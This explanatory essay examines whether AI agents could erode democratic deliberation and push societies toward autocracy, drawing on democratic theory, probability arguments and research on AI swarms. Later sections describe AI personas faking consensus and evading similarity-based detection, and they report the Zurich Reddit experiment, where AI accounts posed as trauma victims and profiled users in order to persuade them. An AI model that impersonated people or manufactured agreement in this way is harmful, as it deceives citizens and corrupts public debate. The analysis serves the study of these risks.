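# Whether AI agents could undermine democratic deliberation and push societies toward autocracy

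## The argument in five steps

Some researchers warn that artificial intelligence, especially AI agents, could ruin the public debate that democracies depend on. AI agents are systems built on a language model that pursue a goal over many steps, using tools and acting with some autonomy. In the fullest version of the warning, large numbers of agents crowd out or fake public debate, the institutions that rely on it fail, and voters turn to a strong leader who dismantles democracy. Work on the subject draws on AI research, democratic theory, political psychology and the study of how democracies decay.

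In *The AI Democracy Dilemma*, the political scientist David Altman (2026) imagines a large European country in the spring of 2029. Posts that read like messages from neighbors fill social media under a patriotic hashtag. An AI model with hidden backers generates them to exploit public anxiety about immigration and a slowing economy. The model drafts a citizens' initiative for mass deportations and a near-total halt to asylum, then runs the signature drive in days, a task that once took activists years. During the campaign, AI personas posing as worried mothers, retired soldiers and jobless factory workers argue for the measure in local dialect across thousands of forums. In a faked recording, a political leader endorses it. The measure passes with 58% of the vote, and a constitutional crisis and violent protests follow.

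Citizens proposed a law and citizens voted on it, as the constitution provides. But the voters had no way of knowing how many of their neighbors really held the view they kept meeting online. Altman's story breaks off at the crisis, with no strongman in it and no end to elections. The full argument goes further:

1. AI agents flood or counterfeit public debate.
2. Deliberation fails: citizens and representatives no longer exchange reasons on public questions in a way that informs decisions.
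3. Institutions fail: public bodies stop doing their jobs, or people stop accepting that they are entitled to do them.
4. The public turns to a strong leader, one willing to override rules and opponents to get things done.
5. The leader dismantles democracy.

Conclusion: by undermining deliberation, AI agents could push a democratic society toward autocracy.

The list makes causal claims as well as putting events in order. If courts lose public trust and voters come to favor a strongman in the same decade, that doesn't show that step 3 caused step 4, because a recession could have produced both. Step 1 covers both counterfeiting, which means passing off machines as people, and flooding, which requires no deceit. A million real citizens could flood a ministry by having their agents write it long letters.

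### The terms

An AI agent takes a goal, plans, acts through tools such as a web browser and adjusts to the results, whereas an ordinary chatbot only answers questions. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) described agents as combining perception, memory, planning and tool use, and thought they might soon perform almost any digital task that humans can. They are already close to this in software. As of December 2026, agents working alone or in large teams often finish jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. Posting on a forum, reading the replies and responding is easier. The open questions are whether operators can keep agent-run accounts hidden, and whether people change what they think or do in response to them.

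The public sphere is the media, forums and associations in which public opinion forms outside the state. It includes national newspapers, union meetings and town Facebook groups.

*How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?* (Summerfield, Argyle and colleagues) defines democracy as government in which the people hold political power, rather than monarchs or oligarchs. Political scientists commonly distinguish electoral democracy from liberal democracy. In an electoral democracy, several parties compete in free and fair elections, and people can speak and organize freely enough for the result to be meaningful. A liberal democracy also restrains the winners through independent courts, a legislature that can check the executive, and rights that a majority cannot simply vote away. A country can lose many of these restraints while its elections remain competitive.

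Autocracy is rule in which voters cannot realistically remove those in power through free and fair elections. Autocracies may still hold elections. In Gardels's interview *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, the historian Yuval Noah Harari observes that dictators keep elections as a facade and win each one with 90% of the vote. Democratic backsliding is the usual name for a shift from democracy to autocracy led by people already in office, who gradually weaken elections, courts, media and other checks. The five-step argument does not cover coups, which bring about the same shift suddenly.

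### Who defends which steps

Few writers defend the whole argument. The scientific article that follows it furthest is *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, a policy paper in *Science* by Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026). They start with AI swarms, which are groups of AI-controlled personas that keep lasting identities and coordinate toward one operator's aim. Swarms can create a synthetic consensus, a false appearance that many independent people agree, and people tend to follow what their peers seem to think more than they follow evidence. As users realize how much of what they read may be artificial, some move to private groups or stop posting, and fewer people take part in shared public discussion. Finally, swarms spread doubts about electoral commissions, courts and statistics bureaus until "emergency" measures, such as postponing an election or rejecting certified results,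 become acceptable.

The article gives that last move one short paragraph and presents it as the extreme case. It describes all its pathways as conditional and names forces that push the other way: people moving to smaller communities, renewed reliance on verified news outlets, and the platforms' own interest in keeping users. Its route also differs from the five steps. The public tolerates what those in office do rather than seeking a strong leader, and the swarm directly creates doubts about courts and electoral commissions, whether or not deliberation has failed first. The article therefore supports the conclusion but barely addresses step 4.

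*AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, a working draft by Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), defends the first three steps more fully. It describes government as a loop in which citizens send in demands, institutions process them, and decisions go back to the public in a form that people can understand and contest. AI can break the loop at each point, even when no single output is harmful. For example, a million polite, well-argued submissions can swamp an agency with a fixed number of staff, even though any one of them would be welcome. The draft lists seven ways in which AI can make democratic and social systems fail, but voters turning to a strongman is not one of them.

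Others argue for only one or two of the steps. In *How AI Destroys Institutions*, the legal scholars Hartzog and Silbey (2025) address step 3. They focus on the rule of law, universities and the free press, which need to adapt to new circumstances without losing their legitimacy. The Loop's *The 'Dead Internet Theory' and the rise of synthetic politics* addresses steps 1 and 2, arguing that the idea of a public sphere collapses once voters cannot tell whether they are debating a human. The article expressly does not base this argument on AI swinging elections.

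Harari comes closest to defending the whole argument, though not in one place. According to Mila's *Yoshua Bengio and Yuval Noah Harari discuss AI, democracy and the future* (2023), he said at a public discussion in Montreal that if people cannot tell a human from an AI, public conversation collapses and democracy cannot survive. His essay *What Happens When the Bots Compete for Your Love?* (2024) argues that before newspapers, the telegraph and radio, no technology could carry a conversation among millions, so democracies existed only in small city-states and tribes, and larger states could only be authoritarian. For step 4, he writes in his book *Nexus* (2024) that people overwhelmed by information they cannot digest "turn for salvation to something they do understand—a human." According to SuperSummary's study guide to *Nexus*, he thinks "digital anarchy" may lead societies to accept authoritarianism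 for the sake of stability.

The premodern parallel gives some support to the claim that large democracies need a working means of mass conversation, but much less to the claim that modern voters, who already have parties, courts and habits of self-government, would respond to a bad information environment by choosing a strongman. The second claim is about how people behave under disorder, so it needs evidence from psychology and elections.

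### Possible, likely, or different because of AI

Each step raises three questions: whether it can happen, whether it probably will, and whether AI agents change the odds compared with a world that has the same politics but no agents. People often treat evidence on one of these questions as evidence on another.

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues open with a case from January 2024, when robocalls imitating Joe Biden's voice reached an estimated 25,000 New Hampshire voters days before the presidential primary and urged them to save their vote for November. The calls show that AI can be used to impersonate a politician, but not how common such operations will become or whether anyone stayed home because of them. A human mimic could have recorded the same message. The draft argues that deceiving voters is an old practice that AI has made far cheaper, while tracing and correcting a deception may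 not have become cheaper at the same rate.

In 2016 the Internet Research Agency, a Russian state-backed outfit, ran fake accounts on Twitter. 1% of users saw 70% of its content, and researchers found no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues cite these figures as a sign of the limits of human labor, since the staff were expensive and slow and could not test and revise their messages quickly. A skeptic will say that the fake accounts failed because strangers' posts seldom change anyone's mind, in which case more and cheaper posts will fail too. The two explanations would lead us to expect different results from AI agents, and the 2016 figures don't show which is right. Schroeder and colleagues add that the agency also wanted to sow distrust, an effect that a study of opinions and turnout would miss.

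Step 5 has already happened without language models. In his interview with Gardels, Harari points to Russia and Venezuela, where voters gave power to someone who then refused to give it up. The remaining question is whether agents make such leaders more likely to win elections, or more likely to keep power once they have won.

The third question is the easiest to get wrong, because democracies were in trouble before agents arrived. Schroeder and colleagues say that the public sphere was already far from ideal and that trust in media, science and government had fallen sharply. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues claim only that AI intensifies existing inequalities in who gets heard. A further fall in trust next year would therefore be weak evidence that agents were to blame, unless it departed from the earlier trend or appeared where agents were most active.

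### What a chain does to the odds

An argument with five steps is less certain than any one of them. The probability that all five happen is the probability of step 1, times the probability of step 2 given step 1, times the probability of step 3 given steps 1 and 2, and so on to the end:

P(all five) = P(1) × P(2 | 1) × P(3 | 1, 2) × P(4 | 1–3) × P(5 | 1–4)

The vertical bar means "given that". Suppose each of these factors is 70%, a figure chosen only for illustration. The whole sequence then has a probability of 0.7 to the fifth power, or about 17%. Someone who accepts the 70% figures may well believe the conclusion anyway, because every step is more likely than not. With factors of 90% the result is 59%, and with 50% it is 3%. For the whole sequence to have a 50% chance, each factor would have to be about 87%.

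This is a good reason to distrust a vivid scenario but not to dismiss the danger, as a well-known forecasting failure shows. The online entry *Multiple stage fallacy* recounts that in August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave him at best a 50% chance at each, which came to 2% at most. By late March, Trump had passed four of the stages and prediction markets put his chance of winning the nomination at 75%. Silver's mistake was probably to judge the late stages as they looked in August. A candidate who has survived the first four is probably stronger than anyone had thought, so his odds for the last two should rise.

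The same can happen with democracies. Suppose there are two kinds of country, fragile and sturdy, and they are equally common. Each of the five steps has a 95% chance of happening in a fragile country and a 45% chance in a sturdy one. An observer who can't tell them apart will give each step a 70% chance, multiply the five together, and get 17%. But the chance of all five steps happening is 77% in a fragile country and 2% in a sturdy one, so the right answer is the average, about 40%. A country that has already gone through four steps is almost certainly fragile, and its chance of the fifth is about 93%.

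Later steps can also reinforce earlier ones. Failing institutions give people less reason to take part in debate, which harms deliberation further. Schroeder and colleagues note that domestic political elites are often among the most prolific sources of manipulative information and may not want to restrain a tool that serves them. A leader already carrying out step 5 therefore has a motive to bring about more of step 1.

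The later steps can also happen without the earlier ones. The Carnegie Endowment expects agents to displace office workers and feed populist anger, which leads to step 4 through the labor market. It also expects agents to give would-be autocrats precise surveillance, which helps directly with step 5. Weyl and Allen (2024), in *The Real Dangers of Generative AI*, warn of the collapse of democracy's foundations and of a second threat, the concentration of public and private power that no electorate controls, which can arise even if public debate does not fail.

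Multiplying the probabilities of the steps is valid as long as each one is conditional on the earlier steps and other routes to autocracy are counted separately. Yudkowsky, quoted in the entry on the fallacy, goes too far when he concludes that nobody should reason this way. Suppose a democracy has a 10% chance of sliding into autocracy over some period without AI agents, and the same chance with agents if any of the five steps fails. With agents, the total is the 17% from the five steps plus a tenth of the remaining 83%, or about 25%, which is 15 percentage points higher than without them. The increase would be smaller if all five steps happened mainly in fragile democracies, since many of those would have become autocracies anyway.

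## What it means for deliberation to fail, and how much democracy depends on it

Public debate has always contained lies, shouting and people who weren't listening. If that counts as failure, step 2 happened long before AI agents existed, and many democracies survived it. A useful definition of failure has to start from what deliberation does for a democracy and describe what would change if it stopped. Some political scientists think little would change, because democracy never depended on deliberation.

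### What deliberation is for

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas made the public sphere a standard subject of social science with a 1962 book. He returned to the subject in *Reflections and Hypotheses on a Further Structural Transformation* (Habermas, 2022), which takes up the old question of why people should obey a law they voted against once they no longer believe that God chose their rulers. He answers that they can accept the procedure behind the law if everyone whom the decision may affect takes part on equal terms and the decision depends on the arguments people made beforehand.

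No country of millions can meet both conditions in a single conversation. Parliaments and courts have rules that favor reasoned argument, but few people sit in them. The public sphere, which is open to every adult citizen, makes no decisions itself but supplies the competing opinions that voters draw on when they vote. Habermas therefore calls its contribution essential but limited. He does not expect citizens to agree. People who think they are right argue harder, and they discover their mistakes by contradicting each other. They only need to share a commitment to the constitution under which they argue.

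In the opening chapter of Parkinson and Mansbridge's *Deliberative Systems* (2012), the political theorist Jane Mansbridge and seven co-authors identify three functions of deliberation: producing opinions and decisions informed by facts and relevant reasons, promoting respect among citizens, and including people on equal terms. For the five-step argument, respect matters mostly because people who lose after a fair hearing have a reason to accept the result.

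The political theorist Hélène Landemore argues in *Why the Many Are Smarter than the Few and Why It Matters* (2012) that a group's intelligence depends more on how differently its members think than on how able each of them is. She adds in *Deliberation, cognitive diversity, and democratic inclusiveness* (2013) that, other things being equal, a larger deliberating group is smarter. She relies on a theorem by Lu Hong and Scott Page about people searching for the best solution to a hard problem. Each person has their own methods and gets stuck at some point. In a varied group, someone else can often improve on the solution one member got stuck on, whereas the ablest individuals may think alike and get stuck in the same places. Under certain assumptions, a random group drawn from a large pool will therefore beat a group of top performers.

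Those assumptions are demanding. *Cognitive Diversity, Binary Decisions, and Epistemic Democracy* (2015) argues that they fail when there are only two options, as in a referendum. The theorem requires that no single person always finds the best answer, and that from any inferior answer somebody can find a better one. With two options, anyone who can get from the worse option to the better one always finds the best answer, so the two requirements can't both hold. The theorem also requires members to agree on what counts as better, and political opponents often don't.

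Even if the objection holds, a majority can be far more reliable when its members judge independently, and this bears directly on AI. Suppose 1,001 people each have a 55% chance of being right on a yes-or-no question and decide independently. The majority will be right more than 99.9% of the time, a result that goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet in 1785. If all 1,001 repeat what one source told them, the majority is right only 55% of the time, however many more people repeat it. People are bad at noticing the difference. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position: AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale*, list "correlation neglect", the habit of treating connected sources as separate, among the things that spoil online debate.

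Enríquez and colleagues also review the evidence that deliberation works. In organized forums, participants learn facts about policy, revise their views and become more willing to accept outcomes they didn't want. But even well-funded forums rarely hold more than a few hundred people, and they rely on trained facilitators and careful sampling. The results show what citizens can do in good conditions, but they are much weaker evidence of what citizens do during an election campaign.

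### When one forum fails and when the system does

Mansbridge and her co-authors conclude that one should judge democratic deliberation as a whole system as well as judging its parts, since one part can make up for the defects of another. Heckling in the British House of Commons is poor discussion, but they point out that it also gives the opposition a reason to look for holes in the government's case. Two partisan news outlets may each be poor sources, yet between them report facts that a cautious middle-of-the-road broadcaster leaves out. Activists who talk only to each other sometimes develop ideas that the rest of society later adopts.

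A forum can deliberate well without improving deliberation in the wider society. Britain's health service convened citizens' juries, small groups of people chosen roughly at random to study a question of health policy, and by most standards they deliberated well. But they also partly displaced the advocacy groups that had been making the case for patients. In Canada, British Columbia and Ontario each asked a citizens' assembly to propose a new voting system and then held a referendum on the proposal. It won 58% of the vote in British Columbia and 37% in Ontario. The British Columbia press had been friendlier to the idea and had explained more about how the assembly worked. Two referendums can't establish that coverage made the difference, but they show how much a good forum relies on others to explain its reasons to the public.

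Mansbridge and her co-authors describe several ways a whole system can fail. Its parts can be so closely tied that one error spreads through all of them. When the United States interned Japanese Americans during the Second World War, no institution took up the better argument. The parts can also be so loosely tied that good reasons in one part never reach the others, as when legislators ignore what climate scientists have found. One institution or social class can dominate the rest, or citizens and officials can become so divided that nobody listens to the other side.

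For step 2, deliberation fails when a society's whole network of debate stops doing at least one of its three jobs, on many issues and for years, and no other part makes up for the loss. Researchers could look for signs of failure in each job.

| Job | Signs of failure | Not enough on its own |
|---|---|---|
| Improving decisions | Officials go on relying on claims that others have publicly refuted; problems well known to experts or residents never come up before the vote | A bad decision after a real hearing |
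| Giving losers reasons to accept the result | In surveys, losers can't name any of the winners' reasons, call the process unfair and refuse to accept the outcome | Anger at losing |
| Including those affected | Some affected groups rarely speak or get replies, and their arguments don't reach the people deciding | Silence from people who could easily speak and don't want to |

All of these need a baseline, since no democracy has ever scored perfectly on any of them. They also rule out some popular evidence. Čerepinko's *AI Agents and the Public Sphere* cites the figure that bots generate over half of internet traffic as evidence that the public sphere is collapsing. But much of that traffic comes from programs that index pages or copy prices and never post, so a newspaper's website can receive heavy bot traffic without any effect on what its readers think.

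### Three debates about a hospital

Suppose a region has to decide whether to close a small hospital and spend the money on a larger one 40 miles away. Residents argue about it for a month on the regional government's online forum, and then an elected council votes.

In one version, a property company that wants the hospital's site secretly runs 9,000 of the forum's 10,000 accounts. Its personas are polite, and every statistic they quote is correct. The forum might still be a good source of arguments, because an argument's soundness doesn't depend on who makes it. But people in a debate also give testimony. If forty residents write that they couldn't reach the larger hospital without a car, the council learns something about the region. It would wrongly think it had learned something similar from personas who write that they would gladly make the journey. The 1,000 real residents also get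 only about a tenth of the attention.

The losers might accept the closure calmly, believing that nine in ten of their neighbors wanted it. A survey of them would show no sign of failure until someone exposed the company, so researchers can't rely on acceptance alone. Whether the wider system fails depends on where else the council gets its information. A public meeting or a door-to-door poll could show that opinion in the region differs from opinion on the forum. But if the local paper takes its stories from the forum and the councillors judge public opinion by the paper, the deception could last until the vote.

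Now suppose that every resident instead sends a personal agent that knows their circumstances, tells the truth and argues only for what that resident wants. Night-shift workers and people who speak the language badly seldom get to public meetings, but their agents can put their case for them. The agents can also read the hospital's full accounts, which few residents would do. This is more inclusive than most town halls, although the council can no longer judge how much people care by how much they write.

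The other two jobs depend on details. If most of the agents run on the same model, they may share its blind spots, and 100,000 of them could bring much less variety than 100,000 people. A resident whose side loses may receive only a notice of the result, without ever having heard the case for closing the hospital. In *The Crisis of Democracy*, an interview with 3:16 AM, the philosopher Cristina Lafont argues that political outcomes can improve only by citizens "changing one another's hearts and minds." Enríquez and colleagues likewise want AI to help citizens reason, not to do it for them.

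Existing democracies also struggle to meet Lafont's standard. Citizens already leave most political argument to representatives, and few read the transcripts. An agent that told its owner the other side's best argument and asked whether she still held her view would do more than most representatives do. This debate fails if the agents' reasons never reach the residents, but it may be better than any the region has had if they do.

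In the last version there are no agents, and every account belongs to a real resident. The residents spend a month insulting each other instead of making arguments, and the quieter ones leave. Anyone trying to learn about the hospital would have learned more from the company's personas, whose statistics were correct.

Yet the insults are at least evidence that people are angry, and the council can find out why. Gaus (2021), who defends Habermas's approach, holds that the claims people bring to a democratic process need not be impartial, well considered or rational, as long as the process is open and participants try to reach understanding. Mansbridge and her co-authors even allow that disrespect is sometimes warranted to get an issue onto the agenda. The system has coped with a useless forum if the councillors hold hearings, discover that people are frightened about ambulance times and deal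 with that before they vote, but not if they spend the month trading the same insults.

### Elections without deliberation

The economist Joseph Schumpeter argued in 1942 that the people in a democracy do not rule and have only the opportunity of "accepting or refusing the men who are to rule them" (quoted in Achen and Bartels, 2016, *Democracy for realists*). The political scientist Adam Przeworski defends this minimal view with the philosopher Karl Popper's argument that elections let citizens get rid of a government without bloodshed.

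Przeworski (1999), in *Minimalist Conception of Democracy*, makes the case by taking away everything else. Imagine that a coin toss, and not a vote, decides who governs. Nobody gives reasons, and rulers have no incentive to please anyone. The losers may still accept the result peacefully, provided that

(1 − x) + V > R

Here x is the winners' share of what there is to divide this term, and the losers get 1 − x. V is what the losers expect from all later terms if the tosses continue, and R is what they expect from fighting. The winners face a similar choice about whether to toss the coin again.

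As an invented example, suppose the winners get 0.7 units each term and the losers get 0.3, and both sides value each term at 90% of the one before. If a fair coin decides who wins each later term, accepting defeat is worth 4.8 units to the losers in the long run. Suppose a rebellion would give them an even chance of taking everything forever, which is worth 5 units before subtracting their losses from fighting. They will accept defeat as long as those losses exceed 0.2 units. If the coin instead favors whoever is in office nine times out of ten, accepting defeat is worth only about 4.3 units, and the losses must exceed about 0.7 to deter them. In this example, a real chance of winning next time keeps the peace without either side persuading the other.

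Real democracies vote, and Przeworski thinks this helps because each side can judge from the result roughly how a fight would go. After everyone has run out of arguments, the losers still have to obey a law they oppose, and the government's authority to make them comes from the vote count. He adds that deliberation may simply harden each side's position.

Przeworski's evidence on how long democracies survive also points to factors other than deliberation. In the data he had in 1999, a democracy with an income per head under $1,000 had an expected life of about eight years. No democracy had ever fallen in a country richer than Argentina in 1976, which had an income per head of $6,055 in 1985 dollars. Democracies also lasted longer where no party held more than two-thirds of the seats. However, Przeworski didn't measure the quality of public debate, and rich countries tend to have more schools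 and newspapers, so income could be a proxy for some of what deliberative democrats care about. He also concedes that elections are not sufficient, and that the quality of a democracy matters for its survival.

### Voters who never deliberated

Christopher Achen and Larry Bartels, two American political scientists, raise a different objection. They argue that most voters pay little attention to politics, choose a party because of their religion, race, class or region, and then adopt its opinions. In 1996, after the US federal deficit had fallen by more than half under Bill Clinton, most Republicans in a survey believed that it had grown. Moderately informed Republicans were further from the truth than the least informed, because they knew enough to recognise which answer suited their party but not enough to know the correct one.

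Swing voters do no better in this account, because they reward or punish governments for things that governments don't control. Achen and Bartels estimate that Al Gore lost seven states in 2000 because voters blamed the party in office for weather that was too dry or too wet. Voters also judge the economy almost entirely by the last few months before the election. Achen and Bartels say that election results in a competitive two-party system are essentially coin tosses. That is a problem for most theories of democracy, but Przeworski's argument holds even if a coin toss decides who wins.

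Together, the two positions give reason to doubt that step 2 leads to step 3. If American voters have never decided by weighing reasons, then the country's courts, agencies and elections operated for generations without that kind of deliberation, and they might carry on much as before even if AI agents wrecked public argument. This would lower P(3 | 1, 2), the chance that institutions fail given that deliberation has failed.

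### How deliberative democrats reply

One reply is that democracy was never supposed to rely on individual voters to do all the deliberating. If people take their opinions from parties and groups, it matters a good deal how those parties and groups form them. *The Group Foundations of Democratic Political Behavior*, a response to Achen and Bartels, argues that group politics depends on people identifying a shared grievance that politics might remedy, which they can hardly do without talking to each other. Achen and Bartels say that ordinary citizens' interests are likely to count only when unions, neighborhood associations and similar groups are active, well funded and answerable to their members. Even by their account, then, someone who could use AI agents to invent hundreds of such groups would damage democracy.

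In *Beyond Deliberative Democracy* (2025), the political theorist Simone Chambers raises a different problem, about where voters' preferences come from. She is answering two authors who see democracy as bargaining among interests, with elections to punish representatives who bargain badly. She asks what stops a representative from manipulating voters' idea of their own interests instead of serving those interests. If the manipulation works, voters reward the person who fooled them. The same question applies to Przeworski's *Who Decides What Is Democratic?*, which calls a regime democratic if and only if people are free to choose and remove governments. A voter can be formally free to remove a government while knowing only what the government wants her to know. The objection is strongest where one side controls most of the information. Where rival parties manipulate voters in opposite directions,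 governments will still lose elections.

Przeworski's inequality also gives public debate a role. The losers need a reasonably accurate idea of their chances, even if they don't need to hear good reasons. Suppose the losers in the fair-coin example wrongly believe that the coin favors the government nine times out of ten. They will act on the 4.3 rather than the 4.8, and if fighting would reduce their payoff by 0.5, they rebel against a system that would have treated them fairly. So even a minimal democracy needs citizens to have reliable information about who won and whether the next contest will be fair. This is much less than Habermas asks for, but AI personas could directly undermine it with false stories about stolen ballots.

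### What remains in dispute

Part of the disagreement between Przeworski and Habermas rests on a misunderstanding. Przeworski rejects the belief that rational discussion would lead everyone to discover a common good, but Habermas doesn't hold that belief. Both expect conflict to continue after discussion ends. They differ over why the losers accept the result. Przeworski thinks they accept it because they may win next time and fighting would harm them. Habermas thinks they must also believe that the contest is over who has the better reasons and that it affects what the government does.

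The attack on the US Capitol on January 6, 2021 fits either account. Habermas sees voters whose interests the political system had ignored for decades. A minimalist can point to supporters of the losing candidate who believed a false story about the count. Power still changed hands two weeks later, which suggests that American institutions could withstand a good deal of failed deliberation, at least on that occasion. Habermas also says that public debate has been losing its power to make politics more rational in almost all Western democracies since about 2000. If he is right, most of them have kept competitive elections through a quarter-century of decline. He blames rising inequality and weakened governments as well as digital media, so we can't tell from this period how much damage bad debate does by itself.

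Some of the disagreement is about why deliberation is valuable, which evidence about how long democracies survive can't settle. In *Sticking to the Long Road of Participatory Democracy*, Lafont says that deliberation matters because it lets citizens take part in governing themselves. A country whose citizens understood nothing about the choice between governments would fall short of that ideal, even if it changed governments peacefully every few years for centuries. The five-step argument, however, is about survival, and how much survival depends on deliberation probably differs between institutions. An election can produce a clear winner after a month of insults. Courts and planning inquiries have to weigh arguments to do their jobs, so a breakdown in reasoning there is already a case of step 3, even if elections go on as usual.

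## Fabricated agreement: AI swarms in public debate

The property company in the hospital example ran 9,000 personas on a single forum. Having people write every post would take a large staff, and until recently anyone who wanted a fake crowd that size had to use accounts that copied each other. Language models remove most of the cost. But step 1 matters only if real people also come across the fake crowd and mistake it for a real one.

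### From botnets to swarms

Schroeder and colleagues define a malicious AI swarm by five features:

1. Its agents keep lasting identities and memories.
2. They work toward shared objectives while varying their tone and content.
3. They adapt in real time to engagement, to signals from the platform and to people's replies.
4. They need little human oversight.
5. They can operate across several platforms.

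Older botnets had many accounts, but these only repeated the same messages on schedules that people set by hand, mainly to make a topic look popular enough for a platform's ranking algorithm to promote it. Platforms could catch them by looking for accounts that behaved too much alike to be independent. Troll farms, whose paid staff pose as ordinary users, could hold a real argument but were slow and expensive. An AI swarm would combine a botnet's scale with a troll farm's ability to argue. Each persona would write in its own style and post on its own schedule, so a simple test for similarity would miss it. Personas would also last, so one could belong to a community for a long time before its operator put it to use.

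Schroeder and colleagues also expect swarms to run huge numbers of small experiments to find what gets a response, and to spread the winning version among the personas. The researchers don't object to tools that people use openly, without impersonating anyone, so the residents' personal agents in the hospital example would not count as a malicious swarm, even if there were 100,000 of them.

### Why agreement is worth faking

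Agreement among strangers is often good evidence. Suppose residents are twice as likely to post that ambulances take over an hour when it's true as when it's false, and a reader starts out undecided. One post should move her odds to 2 to 1 in favor. If ten residents post it, each from their own experience, the odds should double ten times, to 1,024 to 1. If nine of the ten are only repeating the first, the odds should stay at 2 to 1. If a company writes all ten, and would have done so however fast the ambulances were, she should still be undecided. But the ten posts may look the same to her in all three cases. A synthetic consensus exploits this by getting her to react to the company's posts as if ten residents had each written from experience.

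People also read a forum to find out what others think. A resident who concludes that most of her neighbors want the hospital closed may keep quiet or go along with them, without changing her mind about the ambulances.

Even a single sign of approval can attract more. In an experiment published in 2013, Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor gave randomly chosen comments on a news site one upvote as soon as they appeared. Those comments ended up with ratings about 25% higher on average than comments left alone. A single downvote had no lasting effect, because other users corrected it. Rating a comment is very different from voting in an election, however.

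Real people aren't fully independent either, since they read the same newspapers and talk to each other. Statisticians have a way to work out how much independence is left. They treat each voice as a noisy measurement. Averaging n independent measurements cuts the variance, a standard measure of random error, to 1/n of its value for a single one. If the average correlation between the measurements is ρ, where 0 means they are unrelated and 1 means they always move together, the variance falls only to (1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n. It follows that n correlated voices are as informative as

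n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ρ = 0.1, which is only an illustration, 1,000 voices count as about 10. Adding more barely helps, because the result can never exceed 1/ρ. With ρ = 0.01, the same 1,000 count as about 91.

Losing independent voices makes a majority much less reliable. In the earlier example of independent people who each have a 55% chance of being right, a majority of 1,001 was almost never wrong. A majority of ten such people, with ties settled by a coin toss, is right only about 62% of the time. The formula also understates the harm a swarm does, because it covers only random error. An operator's personas share a deliberate slant, which averaging can't remove. Schroeder and colleagues add that real users may repeat what the personas tell them, which would make real voices more correlated too.

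In a thread where 100 people discuss the hospital, 40 might favor closing it and 60 oppose it. If 60 agents join the minority, a visitor sees 100 of 160 participants, or 62.5%, in favor. For a bare majority, 21 agents would be enough. If the visitor knew which accounts belonged to the company, she could count them all as one voice and put support at about 41%. Knowing only that some accounts are fake doesn't help her much, because she can't tell which side to discount.

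The same 60 agents would make almost no difference in a debate among 100,000 people, where they would raise apparent support from 40% to about 40.04%. Agreement is easiest to fake in small forums, where a good deal of public business is done.

### Tipping points in simulations

An operator may not need even the appearance of a majority. In the spiral of silence, a theory the German political scientist Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann proposed in the 1970s, people who sense that their opinion is unpopular tend to keep it to themselves for fear of isolation. Their silence makes the opinion look even less common, so more of the people who hold it go quiet.

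Ross, Pilz and colleagues (2019), in *Are social bots a real threat?*, built a computer model of this process. Simulated people in a network followed rules based on evidence about individual behavior and interacted until one view dominated. The best-connected participant determined which view that was 60–70% of the time. In a highly polarized network, bots that made up only 2–4% of participants could be enough to tip the climate of opinion in two out of three cases, depending on their position and how densely the network was connected. Without bots, each camp would win about half of the runs if the two started level, so this is a large effect for so few bots but well short of control. The model also concerns what people say in public, and those who have gone quiet still hold their opinions and can vote by secret ballot.

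Other models suggest that bots' position in a network matters more than what they post. *Information Pollution by Social Bots* (Lou, Flammini and Menczer, 2019) simulated users who have limited attention and prefer better posts. Bots that penetrated a critical fraction of the network did more damage than bots that produced attention-grabbing content. This gives some support to the fear that swarms will join communities rather than post at them from outside.

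Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, looked for tipping points in groups of language models. In most runs, they repeatedly paired 24 agents at random and had each choose one of two letters. Both agents gained 100 points if their letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent's memory held only its last five rounds. Once the whole group had settled on one letter, the researchers added agents that always chose the other.

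The share of committed agents needed to convert the group ranged from 2% with Meta's Llama 3, a single agent in that model's group of 48, to 67% with the older Llama 2. Agents running Llama 3.1 preferred one letter so strongly that they could abandon the other without any committed agents. For people, Ashery and colleagues cite a threshold of about 25% from laboratory experiments on a similar task, and real-world estimates from 0.3% to 40%.

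To reach thresholds like these, a political movement has to win people over one at a time, whereas an operator can create a committed minority out of AI agents. If an operator adds 25 agents to a forum of 75 real people, the agents make up a quarter of the participants.

But the letters meant nothing, and an agent's only aim was to match its partner. Some social choices are like this, such as which messaging app to use or which word for a group of people is polite. Opinions about a hospital mostly aren't, because voters aren't rewarded for agreeing with strangers. The experiment included no humans, and every group ran on a single model. Ashery and colleagues say future work should cover realistic social networks, conventions that people care about, and mixed groups of humans and agents. Schroeder and colleagues cite the experiment for a different concern, that agents in a swarm might drift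 toward their own norms and drop the limits their designers set.

Using language models as stand-ins for people doesn't solve the problem. *Unmasking conversational bias in AI multiagent systems* argues that the models' own biases may distort simulated debates. In simpler simulations, such as the one by Ross and colleagues, the researchers decide in advance how people react to a hostile climate of opinion. Such a simulation can show that 4% is enough if people react that way, but researchers have to observe real people to find out whether they do.

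Twitter closed a set of bot accounts that had been making Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, look more popular than he was. Over the six months around the closure, the number of tweets mentioning Maduro rose by an estimated 33% once the bots had gone, and critical tweets rose most. Likes for opposition leaders rose by about 21% relative to those for members of the government. The spiral of silence predicts these changes, and the bots were far cruder than a swarm. The closure comes close to a test of the theory, but it wasn't a controlled experiment, and other political news could account for some of the change.

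### Agents among real people

From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. They told the moderators only afterwards, and the moderators made the experiment public in April 2025. The accounts had posted more than 1,700 comments. Some posed as people whose identities gave their arguments extra weight, including a rape survivor, a trauma counselor and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. For some comments, another model first guessed the other person's age, gender and politics from their earlier posts. In a draft paper, the researchers reported high rates of persuasion and wrote that users had never raised concerns that AI might have written the comments. After an outcry, they decided not to publish the paper.

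The personas passed as people even though this forum's users come to scrutinize arguments and are more attentive than most. But Reddit later said it had detected many of the accounts, so the platform may still catch a persona that fools readers. A researcher also checked each comment before it was posted. The experiment is evidence that AI personas can be convincing, but not that they can create a synthetic consensus, because the accounts argued individually and didn't try to fake a majority.

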